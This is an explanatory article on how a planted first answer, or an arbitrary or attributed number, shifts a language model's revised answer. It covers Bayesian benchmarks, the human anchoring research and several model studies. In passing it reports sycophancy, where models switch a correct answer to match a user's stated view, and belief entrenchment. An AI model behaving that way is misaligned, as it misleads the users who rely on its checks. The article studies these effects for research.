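# How a planted first answer changes a language model's revised answer

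## What a seeded revision trial is

A seeded revision trial is an experiment on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A researcher includes an answer to a question in the text given to the model, asks for a final answer, and checks whether that final answer is closer to the supplied one than it otherwise would be. The supplied answer is called the seed, and the final answer is called the revised answer. A seed is planted if the researcher chose it rather than letting the model produce it during the trial. These trials matter because people and programs often ask models to check or improve existing answers, and a check is less useful if the starting answer influences the model's final answer.

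### One trial, with and without the seed

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models for the latitudes of cities and gave two options each time. For Ban Pa Sak, the options were a) 16.8 and b) 25.3, and the right answer is a. They made each wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true figure.

In a trial with a planted seed, the researcher sends the question and then types "My answer is b" where the model's reply would go. In a second message, the researcher points out that the original answer is visible above, says the model may change it, and asks for a final answer. The model might reply, "My final answer is b".

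That reply alone doesn't show that the seed had any effect, because the question is obscure and the model might have picked b anyway. So the researcher runs the trial again without the seed, most simply by asking the question in a new conversation with no earlier answer. Answers collected this way, over many questions or many repeats, form the unseeded baseline.

A stricter method keeps both messages and removes only the answer. Kumaran and colleagues did this by writing "My answer is xx" in the model's turn and explaining in the next message that xx had replaced the original answer. This copy is a matched control. It still contains a second message and an invitation to change, so neither can account for a difference between the two versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final answer is b in 55 of 100 seeded runs and in 30 of 100 control runs. The seed then raises the rate of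 b by 25 percentage points.

### How a model comes to give an answer

A language model works by continuing text. In a conversation, it has only the instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier replies, which the software joins into one long text with markers for who wrote what. The model keeps no separate record of its answers, so if a researcher types "My answer is b" into the model's turn, the input is identical to what it would be if the model had written those words. Researchers can therefore easily plant a first answer or erase one. Kumaran and colleagues could measure a model's confidence in its first answer and then begin the second stage with no trace of the answer or the confidence, which they note is impossible with human participants.

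The continuation comes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Before each token the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. A formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a question with a few lettered options it reads

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(x_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j/\tau)}$$

where $x_i$ is the logit of option $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that evens the probabilities out when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. If the logit of a is 2 points above that of b, then at temperature 1 option a gets 88% and b gets 12%. At temperature 3.3 the split is 65 to 35.

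The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. At temperature 1, the model in this example would answer a in about 88 runs out of 100 and b in the other 12. Even without a seed, two separate runs would disagree about one time in five. Without a baseline for comparison, a changed answer is therefore weak evidence of reconsideration, and an unchanged answer is weak evidence of the seed's influence.

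Researchers can also read the option probabilities directly, without sampling, at the position where the model would give its letter. This reveals shifts that the letters alone would not show. For example, b could rise from 12% to 40% while a remains the most likely answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) uses this method. Its prompts require a letter-only reply, so that each option corresponds to a single token. Its tests repeat every question with the options in different orders, because a model's answers can be biased towards certain letters or positions.

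Raw probabilities are not always a fair measure of confidence. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, Kumaran and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 but computed confidence at temperature 3.3, where it best matched the share of correct answers on a large set of latitude questions. For OpenAI's o1-preview, they had no access to the logits, so they used only the sampled answers.

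Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context too, so a seed can affect the final letter either directly or by changing the reasoning. The probability of b just before the final letter depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that run, and it may differ in another run. A researcher who wants the overall probability has to average over several runs.

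### Anchoring in people

The term anchoring comes from psychology. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. First they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman had rigged the wheel to stop only at 10 or 65, according to the LitCharts study guide to Kahneman's later book, *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

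People can also anchor on their own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave a median of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't extrapolate far enough. This is the classic experiment closest to a model revising its own first answer.

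Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move towards plausible values, and stop too early. Someone who starts at 65 might come down to 45, the first figure that seems acceptable, while someone who starts at 10 might stop at 25. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, object that this only works if the anchor seems wrong, since people have no reason to move away from a plausible number. They accept that it fits some anchors people produce themselves. For example, a person asked for the freezing point of vodka may start at 0°C, the freezing point of water, and adjust down because alcohol freezes at a lower temperature.

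Mussweiler and Strack explain the effect by selective recall, which they call "selective accessibility". To decide whether the African share is above or below 65%, a person considers whether it might actually be 65% and recalls facts that fit, such as that Africa is a huge continent and has more countries than one can keep in mind. Those facts are still fresh when the person makes an estimate. In one test, Mussweiler and Strack asked some people whether the average German car cost more or less than 40,000 marks, and others whether it cost more or less than 20,000. Those given the high figure were then faster to recognise words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW", and those given the low figure were faster to recognise words associated with cheap cars.

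Psychologists have not settled the matter. Simmons et al. (2010) argued that the two explanations are complementary, since people do adjust but are often unsure in which direction, which makes the adjustment hard to detect. Later studies have cast doubt on both explanations. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of the findings behind selective recall. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested whether people anchor more when they have less time to adjust, and found that time made no difference in four preregistered studies with 898 participants.

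As a side result, they found that anchoring was strong when people typed in a number but disappeared when people chose between two options. The study had only 60 participants, so this is not conclusive. Still, many trials on models use the two-option format, and the human evidence gives little reason to expect an effect there.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, reports an average anchoring effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which is large and remains so after corrections for publication bias. But the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is a random number, and also when people have an incentive to be accurate. Both findings are reasons not to treat the wheel of fortune experiment as the standard example of anchoring.

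The strongest replications of anchoring use anchors that carry some information. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) had students estimate 15 quantities. One group saw no anchor, which corresponds to the unseeded baseline in a model trial. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* reports that their result held up in the Many Labs project, which repeated 13 psychological findings in 36 samples. But the Many Labs experimenters told participants whether the true value was above or below the anchor, which is a real but loose hint.

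A LessWrong essay, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, collects evidence against the reliability of anchoring. In two experiments on prices, participants saw the anchor come from a roll of dice, and neither experiment found any anchoring. The original study had used digits from social security numbers. The results may differ because people take a number from an experimenter as a clue unless they can see that it isn't one. In a related experiment, about a third of participants said they thought the number was informative, but the effect was weaker among them than among the rest, which doesn't fit that explanation well.

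### Anchoring and its neighbours

For language models, anchoring means that the final answer shifts towards the seed more than the information in the seed justifies. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin to choose between the two latitudes for Ban Pa Sak, says so in the prompt, and enters the result, b, as the model's first answer. If the model then gives b as its final answer more often than in the control, that is anchoring, because a coin toss carries no information about where a town lies.

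The same movement can be right if the answer comes from a different source. Suppose the prompt says that another model answered b and that this other model gets 90% of such questions right. A model that had given b a probability of 40% should now, by Bayes' rule, give it about 86%. This is justified reliance on a good source, and human studies have the same complication. Estate agents who saw a list price of $83,900 valued a house more highly than agents who saw $65,900 for the same house, but a list price is some evidence of what a house is worth, so some of the shift was probably sensible.

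Sycophancy is when a model moves towards a view because the user holds it. For example, the user writes "I think it's b" without giving a reason, and the model switches its answer from a to b. If the model stays with a when the prompt suggests b without attributing it to anyone in particular, then the user's opinion caused the switch.

Copying is a cruder process in which the model repeats the letter in its context without using the question. Kumaran and colleagues tested for it by planting the wrong answer in a task so easy that the model always solves it, saying which of two numbers is even. The model usually corrected the error, which it would not have done if it were merely copying.

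Choice-supportive bias is extra confidence in an option that comes from having chosen it. For example, a model gives b 60%, answers b, and then gives b 80% with that answer in its context, although it has received no new information about Ban Pa Sak. Kumaran and colleagues took the term from research on human decisions to describe what they found when they compared trials that showed the first answer with trials that hid it. That comparison alone cannot establish whether the effect occurs because the answer is the model's own or because an answer is present at all. To separate these explanations, the experimenter has to keep the answer the same and change who it is attributed to.

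These categories overlap. Sycophancy and choice-supportive bias can both move an answer further than the evidence warrants, so a researcher who measures only the size of the shift will count them as anchoring. Both terms refer to the cause of the shift, which the researcher can't identify from a final "b" alone.

### What researchers use as seeds

"Anchored seed" is not a standard label, and both words have other uses: in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) they belong to the training of models, while the "seed answers" in *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) are samples of a model's own answers added to its prompt. Papers on the subject speak of planted answers, committed turns, prior packages or drafts. What they put into the context is one of four things:

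- An arbitrary number. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* pairs each factual question with a low and a high anchor, and keeps the answer options the same in the control prompts.
- The model's own answer from an earlier turn, as in the main experiments of Kumaran and colleagues.
- An answer falsely presented as the model's own, like the wrong number in their odd-or-even task.
- Another party's answer or draft, which may come from a user, a second model or an earlier step in an automated process. Kumaran and colleagues told their models about an adviser with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser did not exist, and the researchers chose its answers.

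Unlike a bare answer letter, a full draft usually includes reasoning as well as an answer. If that reasoning is good, a model's agreement with the draft may not be a mistake.

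## What unbiased revision would look like

A researcher has to know how far the final answer should have moved before calling a shift anchoring. Three tests are available, and the same result can pass one and fail another. If the prompt states how accurate the seed's source is, Bayes' rule gives the right final confidence. If the seed carries no information, the fair comparison is the answer the model would give without it, called the memoryless redraw. If the question has a known answer, the researcher can compare the model's accuracy after a seed with its accuracy when it re-solves the question without one.

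### The Bayesian observer

Take a question with two options. The model believes that its answer, A, is right with probability $p$. It then reads that a source with accuracy $r$ answered B. If A is right, the source made a mistake, which has probability $1-r$. If B is right, the source got it right, which has probability $r$. Weighting each case by how likely the model thought it beforehand gives

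$$P(A \mid \text{source says } B) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

For a model that is 75% sure and a source that is right 70% of the time, this is 0.75 × 0.3 / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56. The model should keep its answer but be less confident in it. It should switch only if $r$ is greater than $p$, that is, if the source's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

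If the source had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 87.5%. Disagreement should therefore lower confidence by about 19 points, while agreement should raise it by only 12.5, even though the source is equally reliable in both cases. A larger fall than rise doesn't by itself show bias. The expected drop also depends on the model's initial confidence. Disagreement from this source should lower it by 21 points if the model was 60% sure, but by only 6 if it was 95% sure.

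The formula assumes that the model's confidence is calibrated and that the source's mistakes are independent of the model's. The second assumption is doubtful for the adviser that Kumaran and colleagues invented, because their prompt described it as another language model trained on the same dataset. Suppose the model and the adviser are both right on 65% of questions and both wrong on 20%, while only the model is right on 10% and only the adviser on 5%. Their accuracies are still 75% and 70%, but the model should now be only 76% confident when they agree, and when they disagree it is right 67% of the time rather than 56%.

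The formula also describes the model's confidence rather than which letter it answers with. At 56% confidence in the first answer, an observer that always picks the likelier option would never switch, while a model that samples its answer from the same probabilities would switch in 44% of runs.

A weaker test, which doesn't require knowing the source's accuracy, is whether revision leaves the model's confidence unchanged on average. In the example, the model should expect the source to agree 60% of the time and disagree 40% of the time, so its expected confidence afterwards is 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.75, the same as before. This is called the martingale property. It holds because Bayesians who expected new evidence to raise or lower their confidence on average would already have adjusted it.

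He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this to models reasoning about forecasts, contested opinions and the acceptance of conference papers. A second model rated the confidence expressed at the start and end of the reasoning, and they fitted the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

where $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the starting belief and $\Delta b$ the change. For a Bayesian the slope $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. They found it across many models, tasks and prompts. A model that merely started out underconfident would show a positive slope as well, but its accuracy should then improve as it reasons. On the forecasting questions, entrenchment went with lower accuracy.

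Measurement noise pushes the slope the other way. If a reading of the starting belief is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, so even a rational agent will appear to over-react, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out. The test also doesn't suit trials in which the experimenter always plants an opposing answer, because even an ideal observer would predictably go from 75% to 56% every time.

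### The memoryless redraw

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) compares a model's second answer with a fresh draw from the model's own answer distribution that ignores the first answer. This comparison requires no accuracy figure or answer key. If a model answers A in 80% of draws and the researcher plants B, an unbiased revision would return to A 80% of the time. If the model returns to A in only 45% of runs, the 35-point difference is due to anchoring on B.

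If the researcher plants A instead, a redraw gives B 20% of the time, so a change rate of 20% shows no influence from the seed. A redraw can also look like self-correction. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), asking again without showing an earlier answer or any advice corrected about 21% of wrong answers. On moral questions, the models that Huang and Zhang tested changed their answers far less often than a redraw would.

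How large the effect can be depends on the question. A seed can lower the return rate by at most 95 points on a question where the model would otherwise give the other answer 95% of the time, and by at most 55 points where it would do so 55% of the time. Average effects from two sets of questions may therefore differ even if the models behave alike. Dividing the observed return rate by the redraw rate makes the results easier to compare. With a return rate of 45% and a redraw rate of 80%, the ratio is 0.56, so the model makes a little over half of the returns it would make without the seed.

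The redraw rate is an estimate, and the matched control is the best source for it. Huang and Zhang sampled 21 answers to each moral question, and they note that even if all 21 are identical, the model could still have a 13% chance of giving the other answer.

For a model that samples its answers, the redraw is the Bayesian standard only if the seed carries no information. If B came from a source that is right 83% of the time, and the model's 80% for A was well calibrated, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of A to 45%, so the 35-point drop would be correct.

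### Re-solving

Someone who asks a model to check a draft answer mostly wants the right answer, and may not care how much the model changes the draft. A natural test is therefore to compare the accuracy of the model's revised answers with its accuracy when it answers without seeing a draft, given the same documents and the same limit on reasoning.

Suppose a model gets 70% right alone, 85% after a correct seed and 55% after a wrong one. If half the seeds are correct, its overall accuracy is still 70%, so the effect of the seeds doesn't show in the average. If 90% of the seeds are correct, it scores 82%, which is better than working alone but worse than the 90% it would get by copying every seed. If only 30% are correct, it scores 64%, which is worse than working alone.

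The accuracy a model gets by re-solving the question without the draft is therefore the minimum its revisions should reach. A model that can ignore a draft shouldn't do worse overall because it saw one, and with good drafts it should do better. Comparing the two accuracies requires an answer key, so this test suits arithmetic or factual questions. The redraw still works for moral judgements, which have no agreed key.

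### When a seed is evidence

A model's earlier answer carries no new information if the second pass has the same evidence and effort as the first. The first answer came from probabilities that the model can compute again, so seeing one draw from them adds nothing. Philosophers raise a similar objection to the idea that holding a belief is itself a reason to hold it. If it were, people could strengthen the case for a claim just by coming to believe it, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism*. A model with choice-supportive bias makes much the same mistake when it favors an answer because it already gave it.

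The premise holds well for one-letter answers, since a single pass gives the whole distribution. It needs qualifying for models that write out long reasoning, because they produce one attempt at a time, and an earlier attempt is worth as much as a new one. If two equally careful attempts disagree, keeping the first about half the time is not an error. A planted seed isn't a real attempt, but the model can't distinguish it from one, so some of what looks like anchoring may be a fair response to a seed falsely labeled as the model's own earlier answer.

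The premise fails if the first answer relied on something the second pass lacks. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes models that discard their reasoning between turns. If a user asks such a model to clarify a step in its proof, it has to generate a new proof. The second pass may also lack documents that the first one used. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) reports that once the material needed to recompute an answer has left the context, a model can't correct itself even with perfect feedback.

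In such cases the model should give the earlier answer as much weight as a good outside source. Suppose that answers given with a document in view are right 90% of the time, and that the model, now without the document, is 65% sure of a different answer. By the formula above, the earlier answer has an 83% chance of being right. The model would be correct to keep it, even though doing so would fail the redraw test.

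Huang and Zhang ran a small test of whether hidden reasoning matters in practice. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they could re-attach the encrypted record of the reasoning behind its first answer. On the six questions where the model was most uncertain, it changed its answer under pushback in 8 of 360 replies without the record and in none with it. The difference is in the direction one would expect if the record carries information, but the changes came from only three questions, too few to settle whether it does.

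The model should likewise weight an outside seed by its source's accuracy. Most prompts don't state that accuracy, so the model has to estimate it. If it assigns equal probability to the source being an expert who is right 90% of the time and a guesser who is right 50%, it should use the average, 70%, which again gives 56% in the worked example.

This makes it hard to show that a model is anchoring on an outside seed, because almost any shift can be justified by assuming some accuracy for the seed. A researcher can still calculate the accuracy that a shift implies, as with the 83% above, and judge whether it is believable. Stating an accuracy in the prompt is better, although the model may not treat the statement as true.

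### Conservatism in people

Psychologists faced the same difficulty long ago. In an experiment that Ward Edwards described in 1968, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and another is 70% blue. Someone draws 12 chips from one of the bags, putting each chip back before the next draw, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at about 70%, but Bayes' rule gives 97%. This tendency to revise in the right direction but not far enough is called conservatism. *Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* found that people also revised less than Bayes' rule requires after receiving feedback, for all but the most extreme starting beliefs.

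Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010), in *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, argue that this caution may be correct. Experimenters often controlled the supposedly random draws, so participants had some reason to doubt them. Corner and colleagues simulated a participant who assumes that the experimenter reports each draw correctly only 60% of the time. One red chip then raises the probability of the red bag from 50% to 54%, whereas full trust would raise it to 70%. The simulation also reproduced the human finding that conservatism is greater with 70% bags than with 60% bags, but it doesn't establish that real participants had such doubts. *The Bayesian Sampler* offers another explanation: people judge probabilities from a handful of mental samples, and a sensible estimate from so few samples stays away from 0 and 1.

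Studies of advice come closer to seeded revision. According to *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), people typically move only 20% to 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate. In the paper's first experiment, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries and then saw another participant's answers. For one country, the researchers presented an arbitrary number as the person's own earlier answer, and the person's actual answer as the other participant's. The 76 people who didn't notice moved only 39% of the way from the planted number to their actual answer.

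On the other seven questions people moved 23% of the way, so they stuck to the planted number less than to a real estimate. Familiarity may explain part of the difference, since the "advice" was a number they had already given. In a second experiment the planted number was the person's own answer for a different country, which made both numbers familiar, and the shift dropped to 26%. Asking people to answer quickly in a later experiment didn't weaken the effect, which is evidence against the idea that they were inventing reasons for the planted number.

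Trouche and colleagues defend the general habit as vigilance. Other people's interests rarely match one's own exactly, so it is safer to discount what they say unless they seem competent or give good arguments. That is a reason to prefer one's own answer to a stranger's, but it doesn't explain why a model should become more attached to its answer when nobody has offered another. Neither people nor models are always conservative. In some tasks people give too little weight to what they knew beforehand, and Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B gave opposing advice more weight than Bayes' rule allows.

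### Keeping an answer for consistency

Keeping an answer may also be justified without any new evidence for it. Users may want stable answers, and later work may depend on the first one. The philosopher Gilbert Harman holds that people are justified in continuing to accept something unless they have a special reason not to, largely because they can't keep track of their original evidence. Someone may reasonably go on believing that India has more people than the United States after forgetting where they learned it.

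David Christensen objects that the belief about India is reasonable because of other things the person knows, for example that they probably got it from a reliable source and that nobody has ever contradicted it. He contrasts it with deciding, without looking, that a flipped coin landed tails, where holding the belief does nothing to support it. An arbitrary planted seed is like the belief about the coin, while an answer from a long calculation that is no longer visible is more like the belief about India.

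Abelard Podgorski's version of the defence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, separates deciding whether to reopen a question from answering it once it is open. He argues that people can rationally leave a belief alone until something gives them a reason to reconsider it. This would excuse a model that repeats an earlier answer in passing, but it doesn't help much if the user has just asked the model to reconsider.

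A defender would therefore have to show that the model's behaviour fits the consistency motive. Stability is a practical reason to repeat an answer, but it doesn't make the answer more likely to be true, so the model's confidence shouldn't rise. Lawrence Sklar, another philosopher in this debate, defends keeping a hypothesis when its rivals are just as good but no better. By that rule, a model could keep B on a boundary item where its draws split evenly, but not where they favour A four to one. It should also drop a seed that the prompt describes as the result of a coin toss. If the model is still less accurate after wrong seeds than it is without a seed, the defender has to argue that stable answers are worth the extra errors, which is difficult when the model's task was to find mistakes in a draft.

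## Experiments with arbitrary numbers: estimates and grades

The language-model experiments closest to Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune use a number unrelated to the question. A researcher writes "The slot machine stopped on 64", asks how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, and compares the estimate with those given after a different number or no number. As with a seed chosen by coin toss, any consistent movement towards 64 is anchoring.

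Arbitrary numbers make these experiments clear, but also less like a request to check a draft. Nobody proposed 64 as Gandhi's age, so a model can dismiss the number as irrelevant. When a user asks a model to check a draft, someone did propose the number in it, and the model has to judge whether it is right. A model could therefore ignore every arbitrary number and still defer too much to a draft. Many anchoring experiments fall between these two cases because their numbers carry some information.

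### The anchoring index

A shift of five degrees and a shift of five dollars are hard to compare, and anchors that lie further apart have more room to pull estimates apart. The anchoring index of Jacowitz and Kahneman deals with both problems:

$$\text{AI} = \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

In the wheel of fortune experiment, the anchors were 65 and 10 and the median estimates were 45 and 25, so the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The index is negative if the higher anchor produced the lower estimate.

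The index can also be read as a weight. If a model's estimate is $m$ without an anchor and moves a fraction $w$ of the way towards any anchor it is shown, the estimate becomes $m + w(H - m)$ after the high anchor $H$ and $m + w(L - m)$ after the low anchor $L$. The difference is $w(H - L)$, so the index equals $w$. Wheel-of-fortune results can therefore be compared with the advice experiments, in which people moved 20% to 30% of the way towards someone else's estimate. The right weight is 0 for a number from a slot machine but may be well above 0.3 for a good adviser's estimate.

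Raw shifts are a weaker basis for comparison. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured a median shift of 7.17 percentage points in six small, older models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. The wheel-of-fortune experiment found a 20-point shift in people. But the human figure comes from a single question and the model figure from several, so the difference doesn't establish that these models anchor less than people do.

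### Forecasts with a hint

*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024) is an early study of larger models. Lou and Sun asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from a forecasting game. Every prompt contained a background fact, such as last Sunday's temperature, and two versions of each question added a low or a high hint. Each model answered each version 30 times. On the 54 questions with a relevant background fact, the answers moved in the direction of the hints in more than 90% of comparisons. GPT-4's average index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who had answered the same questions.

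Most of these hints were informative, which makes the index hard to judge. For a forecast of Tesla's share price, the hints were the low and the high of the previous Tuesday, $17.55 apart. GPT-4's forecasts differed by $4.20, an index of 0.24, and a sensible forecaster might well do the same. The hints that gave another person's prediction are more worrying. For the temperature in Ottawa, one prompt included a prediction of 60°F from "Tom from PTF" and the other a prediction of 76°F from "Sally from PTF". GPT-4o's answers differed by 15.3°F, an index of 0.96. This is hard to defend, because the prompt gave no track record for either forecaster and last Sunday's temperature of 68°F was available.

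Lou and Sun found that neither telling the model to ignore the prediction nor asking it to reflect reliably helped. When shown both predictions together, GPT-4 answered 68.5 for Ottawa, almost the same as its answer of 68 with neither. But 68 is also the midpoint of 60 and 76, so the model may have averaged the two. On another question, it answered about 235,000 without a prediction and about 454,000 with both, which fits averaging better than it fits the predictions losing their influence.

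Eight of the 62 questions are labelled "irrelevant" because their background fact was irrelevant. The hints had no consistent effect on these questions. But the low and high hints were still useful, for example the fewest and the most upvotes among a forum's last ten posts, so these questions don't test arbitrary numbers.

### Comparison questions and unrelated numbers

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested hints and unrelated numbers separately. Their dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 questions in the style of the original human experiment. For instance, the model first answers whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimates the number. Another 40 questions begin with an unrelated number, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. The researchers ran 11 models, most of them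 100 times per question and condition.

A comparison question counted as anchored if the high and low anchors led to significantly different estimates and the index was above 0.4, the bottom of the usual human range of 0.4 to 0.6. A question with an unrelated number counted as anchored if the number changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model from Alibaba, to about 61% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small one.

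The totals combine two kinds of question with very different results. GPT-4o was anchored on 37% of the comparison questions and 13% of those with an unrelated number. For Qwen3-235B, the figures were 33% and 5%. The stronger models were mostly unaffected by numbers that carried no information. The anchors in the comparison questions lay between half and twice the true value, and asking whether a quantity is above or below some figure suggests that the figure is plausible, so some of the movement on those questions was probably reasonable.

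The scoring rules also count some things that aren't anchoring. Huang and colleagues took the absolute value of the index, so a question can count even if the high anchor led to lower estimates. Their measure for unrelated numbers compares answers with and without the extra sentence and counts any large change, even one away from the number. It averages the size of the differences between separately sampled answers, so a model whose answers vary widely can pass the 20% threshold even without an anchor. Only the significance test can then prevent a false positive. Because annotators picked questions whose answers models were unlikely to know, the percentages apply to hard questions and would be lower on ordinary ones.

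One remedy they tried was to give two models an extra turn and ask them to rethink and give a more accurate answer. The share of anchored questions rose from 40% to 48% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 35% to 38% for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a relevant background fact raised Llama's share to 51% and left Qwen's unchanged. The sample fact they print, the number of households in the UK, is itself a number, which may be part of the reason. Prompts that made the models reason first worked better, at least for Llama.

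### Confidence and resistance

In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) looked for a way to predict which questions are easier to anchor. They used six models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two were base models, trained only to continue text, two were further trained to follow instructions, and two were trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 50 factual questions came from a collection of human anchoring studies, and the anchors came from a slot machine.

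The models didn't write an answer. For each question, Owusu and Feldman fixed nine candidate answers, read off the probability of each, and calculated how much probability moved when the slot machine sentence was added:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{9} \left| P(y_i \mid \text{anchor}) - P(y_i \mid \text{control}) \right|$$

The total variation distance is 0 if the answer probabilities don't change and 1 if all the probability moves to different answers. Confidence here is the probability of the most likely answer under the control prompt.

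More confident answers moved less, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of confidence. Among equally confident answers, accuracy made no detectable difference, so confident wrong answers resisted the anchor about as well as confident right ones. A model's keeping its answer after seeing a planted one is therefore not, on its own, evidence that the answer is correct.

Part of the link between confidence and resistance to anchors may be arithmetic. Suppose an anchor adds 1 point to the logit of a rival answer. By the softmax formula at temperature 1, that raises the rival's probability from 50% to 73% in an undecided model, but only from 5% to about 13% in a confident one. The confident model looks more resistant because its probability moves about a third as far, even though the anchor has the same effect on the logit. Confidence can still help predict which answers will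 change, but the link doesn't show that confident models process the anchor differently.

High anchors moved more probability than low ones. In the instruction-tuned models, high anchors shifted the average estimate in the expected direction on 78% to 86% of questions, but low anchors did so on only 50% to 64%, not much better than chance. Much of the movement from low anchors in these models may therefore be a general disturbance caused by an odd sentence in the prompt. The candidate list may also inflate the effect. In the Gandhi example, both anchors, 64 and 79, are among the nine options, so a model that tends to repeat numbers from its prompt will give them more probability.

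### The same number from two sources

Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested more recent models on 50 factual questions, 30 of them from SynAnchors. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true value, and the low anchor was the true value divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt attributed the anchor to an unrelated random-number generator, and the other attributed the same number to a reliable reference source.

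Because the quantities differ so much in size, Jhang calculates the index from logarithms:

$$\text{AI}_c = \frac{\ln(E_{H,c} / E_{L,c})}{\ln(H / L)}$$

where $H$ and $L$ are the high and low anchors, $E_{H,c}$ and $E_{L,c}$ are the estimates that follow them, and $c$ is the irrelevant or the informative version. Source selectivity is the difference between the two:

$$S = \text{AI}_{\text{informative}} - \text{AI}_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

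If the true value is 100, the anchors are 150 and 66.7. In an invented example, a model estimates 120 and 80 when these anchors come from the reliable source, but 102 and 98 when they come from the random generator. Its indices are 0.50 and 0.05, and its selectivity is 0.45. A model that reacts to any number in its prompt would have two high indices and a selectivity near 0.

The table's last column shows the change in the irrelevant index when the model had to give five weighted estimates instead of one. Brackets show 95% intervals.

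| Model | Index, random number | Source selectivity | Change with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 (−0.16 to 0.09) | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.66) | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.10) | 0.47 (0.34 to 0.61) | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.05) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.18) | 0.18 (0.04 to 0.31) | 0.04 (−0.04 to 0.15) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.07) | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.12) | −0.05 (−0.10 to −0.003) |
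| gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 (−0.94 to 0.98) | −0.04 (−1.29 to 1.10) | 0.16 (−0.78 to 1.13) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.95 (−0.23 to 2.23) | −1.32 (−2.83 to 0.06) | −0.61 (−1.96 to 0.72) |

Random numbers had almost no effect on the estimates of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, while a number from a supposedly reliable source moved their estimates nearly halfway toward it. A sensible reader would respond in roughly the same way.

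Prior knowledge of the answers doesn't explain why the random generator's number failed to anchor GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet, because both models' estimates moved on the same 50 questions when the number came from a reliable source. This was so even though, in a preliminary set of ten questions, 80% of GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates without an anchor and 70% of Sonnet's counted as known. Prior knowledge could explain the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, whose estimates hardly moved in either version. For gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, the intervals are too wide to support any conclusion.

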